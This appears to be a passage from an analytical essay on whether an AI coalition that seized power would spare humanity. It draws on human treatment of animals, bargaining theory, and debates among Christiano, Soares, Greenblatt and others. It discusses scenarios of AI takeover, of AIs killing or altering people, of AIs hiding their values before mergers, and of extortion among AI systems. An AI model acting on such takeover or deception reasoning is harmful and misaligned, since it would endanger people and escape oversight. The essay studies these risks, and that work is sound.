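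For people under AI systems, the screwworm is a more worrying precedent than the giant earwig. The earwig died out through human neglect, but people set out to eliminate the screwworm because it harmed things they valued. Humans might pose a similar threat to an AI coalition if they could build a rival system. The coalition would then have a reason to get rid of people, which its slight concern for them would have to outweigh. It might prefer to remove their ability to build AI instead, much as geneticists hope to remove the mosquito's ability to carry malaria.

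### Would a powerful helper ask first?

In a 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares said he would rather help fish to understand friendship than give them what they want. He guessed that people would treat a young alien civilisation the same way.

Christiano replied that ordinary people try something else if the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike the help. He allowed that some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, might impose a future that the beneficiaries considered as bad as murder. But he thought most people would ask the beneficiaries, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and leave them alive. Helpers who respect other people's independence can do this without a complete theory of what those people would want if they were wiser.

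Soares then clarified his objection. People might hate the help, but he worried more that they would welcome every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He asked what an AI that satisfied preferences would do with a baby, whose present wishes are a poor guide to its interests. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky add other ways that sincerely trying to give people what they want could go wrong. An AI might grant wishes without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity, or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever.

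The exchange made him slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them, rather than kill them as he had previously expected.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection. He expects the concept of kindness to stop making sense to a mind that reflects on it for long enough. People once cared about the gods in the sky and the spirits that made plants grow. Their descendants stopped caring because they no longer found these concepts useful, not because they decided to be cruel. An AI might likewise stop finding the concept of "what existing humans want" useful. If it still cared about something like people, Habryka thought, it might care about an idealised human that suited its taste better than any real one.

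Christiano doubted that reflection would lead people to abandon nearly all their kindness towards those who already exist. Greenblatt thought Habryka's view implied that humans, after enough reflection, would choose to end people's lives against their wishes, and he found this implausible.

The animal cases support Soares on one point, which is that people can care about an animal and still override its objections. Owners neuter dogs, breeders reshape them and vets treat them while they struggle, and most of these people care about dogs. Christiano could answer that a dog can't understand an operation or explain why it would refuse one, so its owner has to guess at its interests. His claim was about a weaker species that could communicate clearly, and no such species exists.

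People can guess wrongly even when they are trying to help. In 1965, a British government committee on farm animals recommended against fine wire mesh for the floors of hens' cages because it thought heavier mesh would be more comfortable. When researchers later let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine mesh. The example supports Christiano's view to the extent that someone did test what the hens preferred, but it also shows how easily a well-meaning group can decide before anyone has checked.

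Only people have been able to refuse help in words, and governments have respected some refusals and overridden others. From the 1880s, Canada placed about 150,000 Indigenous children in residential schools that aimed to replace their languages and customs. Many parents objected, and the government made attendance compulsory. Officials said they were helping, although they also wanted to end Indigenous claims and ways of life. On North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants shoot arrows at visitors, Indian officials made trips with gifts for decades. They largely gave up trying to make contact in the 1990s and banned others from going near. But the island is small and India had little use for it, whereas Canada wanted land. Christiano's rule seems to hold best when the stronger party gives up almost nothing by accepting a refusal.

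Habryka's prediction is harder to test because no human society has reflected for as long, or with as much power, as he imagines. There is some evidence that people who think more about animals come to care about different things. Conservationists mostly value species, while animal-welfare advocates value individual animals, and a few philosophers would alter nature to reduce the suffering of wild animals. These groups start with similar sympathies but disagree about questions such as whether to shoot feral cats. However, hardly any of them want to replace existing animals with better ones, the outcome people would have most reason to fear from AI.

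The closest parallel to Habryka's idealised human may be the "dire wolves" that the American company Colossal Biosciences announced in 2025. Dire wolves died out about 10,000 years ago, and the company's scientists edited 14 genes in grey wolf cells to produce large white pups that resembled them. They created the animal that people admired by altering one that already existed. But they made only a few, and grey wolves were no worse off.

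An AI system would understand what people said to it far better than people understand hens, so it could not kill or alter people out of ignorance of their wishes. It would have to disregard those wishes or change them. A system more persuasive than any human might easily change them. This weakens Christiano's safeguard, because a refusal protects people only if the AI does not try to change their minds.

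Judging an outcome by whether individuals live as they would choose has the same problem, because a keeper can meet that standard by changing what its animals want. Hens born blind peck each other less when crowded, and philosophers have debated whether breeding hens to be blind would be a kindness. If the standard is contentment, it could be. To rule this out, one has to ask what the hens, or the people, would have accepted before anyone changed them.

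*AI 2027* (2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains an extreme version of such an outcome. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Later they keep engineered, human-like creatures that sit in imitation offices, look at reports of what the AI systems are doing and approve of everything. The scenario compares their relation to humans with that of corgis to wolves. The creatures might be numerous, healthy and happy, and someone who counted only humanity's surviving relatives might call the ending a success, although none of the people who died would have chosen it.

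## How a small preference survives or disappears in a compromise

Any outcome people might hope for under an AI coalition, from bare survival to lives of their own choosing, would take resources that the coalition could use for something else. Slight concern for people might be enough to secure those resources, or it might have no effect. Which happens depends on what form the concern takes, how many members share it and how they combine their goals.

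### Three forms of slight concern

An agent with a budget share for people spends a fixed fraction of its resources on them, however rich it becomes. If the fraction is a millionth, an agent with a million dollars spends one of them on people, and if it later has a million stars, it spends one of those.

An agent that places a fixed value on people's survival weighs it against whatever else it could do with the resources. For example, if it valued their survival as much as one extra star, it would spare them only if that meant giving up less than a star.

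A constraint, such as a rule against killing people, limits what an agent may do. The agent obeys it without weighing what it gives up by obeying. A constraint still reflects only slight concern if it forbids very little, or if it stops applying once obeying it would mean giving up a lot.

Whether concern works like a budget share depends largely on how quickly the agent's other goals reach diminishing returns. Suppose that an agent spends a fraction x of its resources on people and the rest, 1 − x, on its main goal. It gives people a weight of w and its main goal a weight of 1 − w. If its utility is linear, each extra unit of resources adds the same amount, and the agent maximises:

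wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) − (1 − 2w)x

If w is less than a half, 1 − 2w is positive, so every unit spent on people lowers the total and the best choice of x is zero. People get nothing whether the weight is 49 per cent or a billionth.

If the agent's utility is logarithmic, each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same amount. The agent maximises:

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

An extra unit now matters half as much to a goal that already has twice the resources, so its value is proportional to 1/x for people and 1/(1 − x) for the main goal. At the best split, the agent gains nothing by moving a little from one goal to the other:

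w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x)

Multiplying out gives w − wx = x − wx, so x = w. A goal with a weight of a millionth gets exactly a millionth of the resources. This share does not depend on the total, so it stays the same even if the agent becomes a billion times richer.

Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption. The logarithm of x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so the agent would regard leaving people with nothing as infinitely bad. Square roots also give diminishing returns, but they stay finite at zero. With utilities of √x and √(1 − x), the same method gives people a share of about w² when w is small, so a weight of a millionth gives them only a trillionth. That is a thousand times less than a billionth, the upper guess for the share needed to spare people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth,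 so an AI of this kind might scan people's brains and use up the Earth.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrated a fixed value with an AI that loses 1 unit for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. The reader thought this AI would accept a small delay to its expansion rather than kill eight billion people. But to this AI, eight billion units are worth only eight million stars. Another commenter supposed that preserving the Earth would mean giving up one galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The AI would then give up 100 trillion units to save eight billion, or 12,500 times what it saved. It would spare people only if it valued each of them at more than 12.5 stars.

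### Peaches and apples

The commenter who brought up the galaxy thought that Greenblatt had skipped a step. A slight preference for saving the Earth would matter only if the AI's other desires had such steeply diminishing returns that another hundred billion stars would be worth little to it. The commenter gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Her utility is linear, so a tenth peach is worth as much to her as the first. If the fruits are the same price and she can afford ten pieces, ten peaches are worth $50 to her, and each apple she takes instead lowers the total by $4.95. Even some taste for variety might not lead her to buy apples, since someone who is happy with her five favourite fruits never buys her tenth favourite.

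Greenblatt denied that he was assuming this. He meant an agent that would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources even after learning that it was extremely rich. He also pointed to motives that are not about how matter ends up arranged. He wrote that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Greenblatt is right that his definition does not require diminishing returns, because a constraint could lead an agent to make the same sacrifice. But an agent that always spends the same fraction of its resources on people behaves as if its utility were logarithmic, so it was fair for his critic to ask what would make an AI behave that way. The critic accepted that many people care in proportion to their wealth, but thought this a poor description of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns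 reward. In another comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader called this way of caring a human failure to respond to large numbers, and argued that a superintelligence with the same failing would be much worse at other tasks. Greenblatt answered that an advanced AI's preferences might be neither linear nor only about the final arrangement of matter.

The objection about large numbers is somewhat persuasive against budget shares but not against constraints. Many mathematicians have rules they won't break for gain, and a system that is excellent at arithmetic can have them too. Nobody can yet observe how a system that controlled galaxies would divide them, so the disagreement is about which goals training tends to produce. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that AI systems would care enough about keeping people alive, for its own sake, to devote more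 than a ten-billionth of their resources to it.

The critic's second argument was about plans with many steps. It concerned a system that usually picks the option it likes best but sometimes picks a lesser one. If a single choice settled the Earth's future, the system would have some chance of choosing to preserve the Earth. But if preservation took 100 steps and the system had a 10 per cent chance of switching to something better at each one, it would finish only about three times in 100,000. The preferences a system reports when asked a quick question may therefore reveal little about what it would carry through.

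Even a true budget share might not reach people if too many other causes compete for it. Suppose that an AI sets aside a fraction w of its resources for causes it cares about slightly, and that there are n of these, each costing a fraction c. It can pay for all of them only if:

n × c ≤ w

If a system gives a millionth of its resources to small preferences (w) and each cause needs a billionth (c), it can support 1,000 causes, so people would have to be among its first 1,000. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Bernard Arnault, who could give away $77 about 2.2 billion times before running out of money, while far more than 2.2 billion things cost $77. People have some advantage, because AI systems learn from human writing and work with humans from the start. But one reader of Greenblatt's notes observed that a system that also cared about whales and chimpanzees would need more resources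 to act on its good intentions. Another suggested that a system might prefer an imitation of humanity that needs fewer resources, much as a soft toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

### What a minority can pay for

With several AI systems in power, people could survive even if most of them did not care. Let s be the share of all power and resources held by the members that care about people. Let w be the fraction of their own resources that they would give up, and c the cost of sparing people as a fraction of everyone's resources. The caring members can cover the cost if:

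s × w ≥ c

Suppose that they hold a tenth of the power and would each give up a millionth of what they have, and that sparing people costs a billionth of the total:

0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001

That is 100 times the billionth they need. With the same w and c, members holding a thousandth of the power would have just enough.

The rest of the coalition would also lose a little by waiting or by leaving the Earth alone, so the caring members would have to compensate them. Trades like this can bring large gains when one side's goal is easy to satisfy, and keeping people alive is such a goal. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, describes a society in which most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority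 takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. According to the essay, the gains would likely be much smaller between two groups that each want as many resources as possible for different purposes.

A caring member would also have a strong reason to bargain instead of fighting. Tomasik argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that rivals for power may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all contest. If a member with a tenth of the power had a one-in-ten chance of winning such a contest, people would have roughly the same chance of surviving. A deal could make their survival nearly certain in exchange for a billionth of the total.

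The condition becomes much harder to meet as c rises. Greenblatt's notes describe AI systems so impatient that a month's delay would lose them more than a millionth of everything they value. If sparing people takes a month, the caring members in the example can cover less than a tenth of that loss. In a race where slowing down means losing 1 per cent of all resources, even a coalition in which every member cared would have to give up that 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times as much as a millionth.

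Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. He thinks AI systems in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he lists neglect as one way that people could die.

### Slight concern as a public good

The caring members might be too weak to pay separately. Take a coalition of 1,000 equal members, each willing to give up 5 parts in 10 million of its resources. For one member acting alone, s is a thousandth:

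0.001 × 0.0000005 = 0.0000000005

This is half of the billionth required, so no member can save people by itself. All 1,000 together would be willing to give 500 times what is needed, so if they share the burden equally, each gives only a billionth of its resources. Two members could just manage it if each gave the most it was willing to. If their concern were 100 times weaker, it would take 200 members.

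In economics, a public good benefits everyone who values it, whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies this idea to things that people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each member of the coalition would rather pay a small part of the cost than let people die, but would prefer to let the others pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some contribute and others benefit for free from cases where nobody produces the good. Ecuador's appeal for money to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground came close to the second kind, because other countries gave almost nothing.

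A coalition can even rescue a preference that linear utility would extinguish in a single agent. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each of them can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. She values the simulations 1,000 times as much. Acting alone, all of them choose simulations. If they all agree to choose civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her:

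1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

Everyone ends up 1,000 times better off by her own standards. The same thing happens in a weighted sum. Each private goal has one supporter, while the shared goal has a million, so its small weights add up. With N equal members that each value the shared good at a fraction m of their private goal, the shared good wins when:

N × m > 1

In a coalition of three, m would have to be more than a third, which is too large to call slight concern. A million copies of one AI model might also share the same main goal, and that goal would then gain as many supporters as concern for people would.

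Forethought finds that the result depends on the shape of the members' preferences. If private goals have diminishing returns, one ruler can give more to the shared good than many separate owners do, because the ruler soon has enough for private goals while each small owner still wants more. For several common kinds of diminishing returns, many owners who coordinate do better than either. If everyone spends a fixed share of their budget on the shared good, coordination does not change how much they give. But it could still decide whether people live, because 1,000 owners who each budget half of what is needed to save anyone will save nobody until they combine their budgets.

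Agreements to combine budgets are hard to design. In an assurance contract, each member promises to pay if enough others do. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1 per cent as much as a dollar spent on themselves, with a contract that takes effect if 90 per cent sign. It succeeds about a third of the time, because each person hopes enough others will sign without them. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent, the contract would bring each signer $900 of value for $1 if it took effect, but the chance of that is about one in 100,000. If the contract requires every signature, nobody gains by holding back, but it fails if even one person refuses.

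AI systems might predict each other well enough to make unanimous contracts work, but they might also be able to rewrite their own goals. A member that expected to be offered such a contract could remove its concern for people beforehand, so that the others would leave it out and contribute without it. Every member would have the same reason to do this, and people could lose all their supporters before the talks began. Forethought therefore has more confidence in a government that can tax everyone, although it thinks a promise to include anyone who had ever cared might help. AI systems that merged their goals would have something like a tax, since the merged system would control all the resources. But each member would still gain by hiding its concern before the merger and relying on the others' concern to direct resources to people.

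### Weighted sums, bargains, votes and vetoes

We can compare ways of reaching a joint decision using the same figures as in the example of a caring tenth. Ten equal members have a billion units of resources each, and sparing people takes one unit from every member. One member would give up 1,000 units to save people, and the other nine do not care.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all make consistent choices under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the group must act as if it maximised a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem does not determine the weights, which in a coalition would probably follow power. With equal weights, sparing people adds 1,000 units to the sum and subtracts 10, so people survive and the caring member does not have to compensate anyone.

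In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution, in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. For two parties, this is:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are what each party would get if the talks failed. When the members can pay each other in resources that all of them value linearly, Nash's solution divides the total gain equally. If people die when the talks fail, the gain from sparing them is 1,000 − 10 = 990 units, or 99 for each member. The caring member would have to pay each of the other nine 100 units, one to cover its loss and 99 as its share of the gain. People would survive, but the caring member would pay a total of 900 units to members whose combined loss from sparing them is nine units.

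In a simple majority vote, people lose nine to one because each indifferent member would rather keep its unit. If the caring member could buy votes, it would need five more, at slightly over one unit each. If six members each valued people's survival at just over one unit, people would win without any payments, much as hens did in California.

A veto again protects people only if they are safe by default. If leaving the Earth alone requires everyone's consent, each of the other nine members can refuse until the caring member compensates them, and the last to agree can demand almost all of the 1,000 units.

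Now suppose that one of the nine dislikes people and would give up 2,000 units to be rid of them.

| Decision rule | One member cares and nine are indifferent | One of the nine wants people gone |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | People survive, since 1,000 is more than 10 | People die, since 1,000 is less than 2,010 |
| Nash bargaining, if people die when talks fail | People survive, for payments of 900 units | People die, because the caring member cannot pay enough |
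| Majority vote without payments | People die | People die |
| Veto over killing people, which its holder cannot sell | People survive | People survive |
| Veto over killing people, which its holder can sell | People survive | People die, because the hostile member can offer more than 1,000 units |

A member with slight concern would trade away its veto if offered enough in return, so the only safe veto in the table is one that nobody can trade. A mild dislike would do less damage. If the hostile member would give up only 500 units, both the weighted sum and Nash bargaining would still save people.

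A coalition member who is indifferent to whether people live or die can become dangerous to them once another member cares. Suppose the coalition has agreed to leave people alone, but the indifferent member threatens to kill them unless the caring member pays. If the threat is believable and the indifferent member would lose nothing by carrying it out, the caring member would pay up to 1,000 units to prevent it, and Nash's solution would set the payment at 500. The indifferent member gains by changing what happens if the talks fail. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who cares nothing for animals but threatens to mistreat them because Bob does care. Whether or not Bob pays, he would have been better off if Alice had never existed. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, his concern for the animals will have led to their mistreatment.

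A forum post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, found a similar problem in a proposal for an AI that would serve all of humanity. Delegates for every person would bargain, knowing that if they failed to agree, a random person's wishes would prevail. Someone who wanted everyone else to suffer could then demand concessions, and the more suffering he wanted, the more the others would concede to prevent it. The post considers allowing only changes that leave nobody worse off, but among billions of people no such change exists. Removing the random choice would bring back the danger of majority rule, under which 51 per cent could have the other 49 per cent tormented just because they thought it would be "sort of nice".

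A weighted sum leaves no room for threats once the members have fixed the weights, but it requires them to put their utilities on a common scale. One method adjusts everyone's utilities to have the same spread across the possible outcomes. The forum post shows that this favours fanatics. Suppose a member gives one of a million possible outcomes a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The standard deviation of its utilities is about a thousandth, so the adjustment multiplies them by 1,000. For a member whose utilities range evenly from worst to best, the adjusted difference between worst and best is only about 3.5. The fanatic could outvote about 280 such members even if its favourite outcome were the worst possible one for all of them. An AI with a single narrow goal could therefore gain influence at the expense of members that cared about many things, including people.

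### Which form fits the treatment of animals

Human spending on other species looks most like a budget share. Forethought argues that people allocate money this way today, because those who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely change how much they give. The shoppers who offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 fit this pattern, as does the American government's budget for endangered species, which did not keep up as the list grew.

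Decisions about land and food look more like those of people who put a fixed value on other species and compare it with what they would lose. Governments often stop protecting a nature reserve when its land becomes valuable, and voters usually reject expensive animal welfare laws. However, people who set aside a share of their budget for other species could make the same choices, because that share also runs out when the cost gets high enough.

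The law contains some real constraints. The Endangered Species Act was one until the Tellico ruling led Congress to allow exemptions. A constraint that the majority can repeal works like a fixed value with a delay. The delay can still be valuable, as the survival of the state pork laws suggests.

The best way to tell a budget share from a fixed value is to see what people do as they get richer, because only someone with a budget share gives more. Since 1990, the world has become much richer and more than doubled the proportion of land it conserves, which counts against a value fixed in money. But so much of that land was cheap that the increase is only weak evidence for a constant share. The number of chickens killed per person also rose, so growing wealth has not generally made people put animals ahead of their own comfort.

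The truth may lie between the two, with concern growing more slowly than wealth. Suppose people give twice as much to help other species each time they become ten times richer. If they became a billion times richer, they would give 2⁹ = 512 times as much, but the share of their wealth that they gave would fall to about half a millionth of what it had been. The 2,200 millionths of world output that now go to nature-based solutions would shrink to about one billionth, which is roughly the largest share of its resources that Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI would have to give up to spare people. If only three millionths count as concern for the animals themselves, the share would shrink to between one and two trillionths, which might be enough to keep people as software but probably not to leave them the Earth.

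## Adjusting for the differences between people and AI systems

An AI system that set aside a billionth of its resources for people would protect them only if sparing them took no more than that. Sparing animals takes a far larger share of humans' resources, and AI systems would differ from humans in other ways that affect the forecast. Some of these differences improve people's prospects and others worsen them.

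### What a delay would lose

Christiano and Greenblatt both estimate how much keeping people alive would delay an AI. An AI trying to acquire as much matter and energy as possible would build factories quickly, ruining Earth's climate before the work was done. To keep people alive, it would have to build more slowly or shelter them first. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that this would slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the delay would probably matter more than the resources people used. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky's picture of very rapid AI progress would imply a delay of only hours or days.

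A month matters so little because the universe is so large. Its expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space lost in a year is roughly:

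3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

A month's delay loses about 1 part in 66 billion. Even a delay of five years would lose slightly less than a billionth.

People would have to give up much more to spare animals than AI systems would to spare people. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) reports that farms cover 44 per cent of habitable land and that livestock and their feed take up 80 per cent of that farmland, which works out to about 35 per cent of all habitable land. Meat, dairy and farmed fish supply 17 per cent of the world's calories and 38 per cent of its protein. If sparing people would take a billionth of what AI systems have, the 17 per cent is 170 million times as large a share.

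That comparison overstates the sacrifice, because people could replace the food. According to Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021), a world without livestock would need only about a quarter of today's farmland. People would lose foods they like and, in many places, their livelihoods, but they would not have to go hungry. Still, slight concern has not led most people to accept losses anywhere near this large.

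The strongest reason to expect people to fare better under AI than animals have under humans is that an AI would give up little by sparing them. Concern too weak to free hens from cages could still be enough to save humanity. The astronomy behind the estimate is solid, but the length of the delay is a guess. The estimate also assumes that the AI has no special use for the Earth. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre, and such an AI would have to give up much of what it wanted in order to spare people.

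### Racing instead of agreeing

The estimate also assumes that the AI can wait without losing much. The table shows, for four hypothetical cases, how much of its resources an AI would lose by waiting a month. In the last two cases, two rivals start out equal, only one of them waits, and they later divide space in proportion to the size of their industries.

| Situation | Loss from waiting a month |
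|---|---|
| Patient, with no rivals | 1 part in 66 billion |
| No rivals, but values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait | 1 part in 1,200 |
| One of two rivals whose industries double every year | 1 part in 35 |
| One of two rivals whose industries double every month | 1 part in 3 |

In the last case, the AI that waits ends up half the size of its rival and gets a third of space instead of half. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would wait only in the first case. A discount rate of 1 per cent a year is low by human standards, so the AI would have to be extraordinarily patient to wait. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from people beforehand.

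If both rivals agreed to wait, each would lose only 1 part in 66 billion. In the fastest race, a binding agreement would thus reduce each rival's loss from restraint by a factor of about 20 billion. A race resembles the egg market, and a binding agreement resembles the vote on Proposition 12, but the ban on caged eggs did not make cage-free eggs cheaper to produce. Agreement could therefore matter much more to people under AI systems than it did to hens.

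Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, racing is less of a danger, but people's survival depends on whether that one AI cares about them. Greenblatt adds that many systems might not want to expand fast. A few that did would still expand unless the others agreed to stop them or fought them.

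Competition might also remove concern for people. AI systems will probably build other AI systems, and those best at seizing resources will leave the most successors. After many generations, hardly any might care about people. But this depends on how a system acts on its concern. Suppose an AI starts at the same size as its rivals, spends a steady millionth of its output on people, and grows a millionth more slowly as a result. When its rivals have doubled in size 100 times, to about 10³⁰ times their original size, it will be only 0.007 per cent smaller than they are. Competition would hardly affect such a concern, though a system that paused its growth for a month out of concern for people would quickly fall behind.

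A patient AI could avoid the penalty by competing ruthlessly now and acting on its concern for people after the competition ended. Its values would survive, but it would have nobody left to help unless it had kept people alive or stored scans of their brains. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that even minimal concern could last indefinitely if AI systems coordinate well enough to stop their descendants' values from drifting, which again makes an early agreement crucial.

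Experiments provide some evidence that competition makes behaviour worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote competing messages, and the researchers trained them on the ones the audience preferred. Harmful content such as false claims became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest relative rise was in one model's social media posts, where the share with disinformation went from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Even after training, most of the models' messages had none of the problems the researchers looked for.

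Competition does not always reward harm. In a tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents chose posts to earn "karma", and those that picked the fewest harmful posts finished at the top. Nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. But this market removed some harmful posts and penalised the agents that had chosen them. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), judges who focused on the task also reduced harmful behaviour among AI agents in competitive debates. AI systems competing for space would have no such moderator or judge unless they created one themselves.

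### People can fight back

Few animals can threaten a modern society, but people could threaten an AI coalition, at least early on. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a rival AI.

Christiano thinks this danger comes mainly from weak AI systems, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or have no reliable way to disarm them except by killing them. He wrote that a moderately advanced AI civilisation could keep its chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued similarly in the same discussion that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the person needs to stay alive, and that the guards could also run the human settlement.

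Greenblatt also expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for it to ensure victory without killing them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If there are many rogue systems, at least one is more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic. But an AI might spare people because it temporarily needed human allies.

Wolves are a closer precedent here than pandas. By the 1930s, American government hunters and trappers had killed nearly all the wolves in the western states, largely to protect livestock. In 1995, when many more Americans wanted wolves back, biologists brought some from Canada to Yellowstone National Park. An AI coalition might likewise become more tolerant once it was secure, but there would be no people elsewhere to replace those it had killed. The threat people pose makes the forecast considerably worse for the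 takeover period and only slightly worse for the time after it.

### People can say what they want

Unlike hens, people can tell an AI what they want, so it would be unlikely to harm them through ignorance. They can also consent, which might reduce the resources an AI has to give up. Greenblatt does not count it as death if someone agrees to have her brain scanned and run as software. If everyone agreed to this, people could survive on about a trillionth of the AI's resources instead of a billionth. But their agreement would mean very little if the only alternative were death.

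People's ability to tell an AI what they want would not settle what it should do for them, because they want conflicting things. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that fulfils people's wishes for revenge as readily as their wishes for love. In another example, an AI puts human minds into a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first to master that world become its permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer both examples as illustrations, not predictions.

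Being able to speak would probably improve people's lives if an AI cared about them, but it would do little to make the AI care. Speaking out did not help the parents who objected to Canada's residential schools.

### Concern from evolution, concern from training

Human concern for other species came from evolution and culture, while today's AI systems get their preferences from training. They first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, and developers then reward them for behaviour that people approve of and for completing tasks.

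Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from many accidents. Early humans depended on trading favours, lived mostly among relatives and allies, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. AI systems have a different history, so he expects almost none of them to be kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list, because if ten separate things made humans kinder, other kinds of mind will probably have their own causes of kindness. AI systems have obvious ones, since developers train them to imitate people and select them for doing what people like, whereas nothing comparable made humans care about other species such as frogs.

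In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith also argues that evolution could not make humans want to spread their genes as such, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their history. AI systems learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so training could build their motives around those concepts. He accepts that an AI could understand such a concept without caring about it.

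Yudkowsky and Soares agree that current systems often behave humanely, but doubt that this behaviour would continue in a system that could reshape the world. They write that even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. Even if a young AI picked up a faint preference for people's freedom, they mostly expect it would lose that preference as it reflected on its goals and rewrote itself. They also doubt that a crowd of AI systems would include some kind ones. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that making one AI in ten good might get people a tenth of the universe, but that developers are nowhere near able to do even that.

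Later training could also remove concern that earlier training had created. Christiano agrees that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage. *Moloch's Bargain* provides some evidence for this, although its results are more about honesty than kindness.

Today's systems are also an imperfect guide to future rulers, because the forecast is only about AI systems that have seized power, and training has probably worked worse on those than on others. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that if developers made AI systems care about people, there would be no takeover. The reader put the chance that a takeover AI would spare people because of preferences from its training at about 1 per cent.

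The effect of this selection is easy to calculate for invented numbers. Suppose that 80 per cent of advanced systems would care slightly about people. If a system that cares has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power and one that does not has a 30 per cent chance, then the share of successful takeovers by systems that care is:

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 40 per cent

Selection halves the figure in this example. Selection would have no effect if slight concern did not make a takeover less likely, and slight concern may well be too weak to do so. Training on human writing therefore seems to make slight concern more likely than it would be in an alien mind, but the polite behavior of current models is a poor guide to how much.

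### Minor aims that nobody gets round to

A coalition could care about people and have resources to spare but still fail to help them, just as human organisations neglect minor aims outside their main work even when those aims need few resources. Greenblatt attributes this partly to the effort of arranging something so minor. Species' long waits for protection under the Endangered Species Act are a partial example, though opposition and small budgets also caused some of the delays.

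AI systems should find it easier to look after people than people find it to look after other species, because AI systems can copy themselves. A coalition that ran a quadrillion copies of its members could assign a million of them to human welfare and use only a billionth of its workforce. But those million copies could not protect people on their own, because every plan that affected the air, the oceans or the sunlight would have to allow for human needs, and a single planner that forgot could kill everyone. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that AI systems would want to save people and never get round to it. No experiment has tested this on anything like the scale he has in mind, so the estimated risk of neglect deserves only a modest downward adjustment.

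### Groups of today's models

Developers already run AI agents in teams, so researchers can study how groups of them behave. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes from earlier work that making each agent safe on its own does not guarantee a safe group. The experiments still differ greatly from an AI coalition. They use models trained to be helpful, in short tasks with no real stakes, and none of these models holds power over anyone or can rewrite its own goals. The experiments can show how being in a group changes a model's behaviour, but they provide almost no evidence about what a misaligned coalition would want.

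Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Working alone, each model first rated the harmful act. Copies of the same model then discussed it in groups of two or three for six rounds and rated it again. All six models accepted direct harm more readily in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

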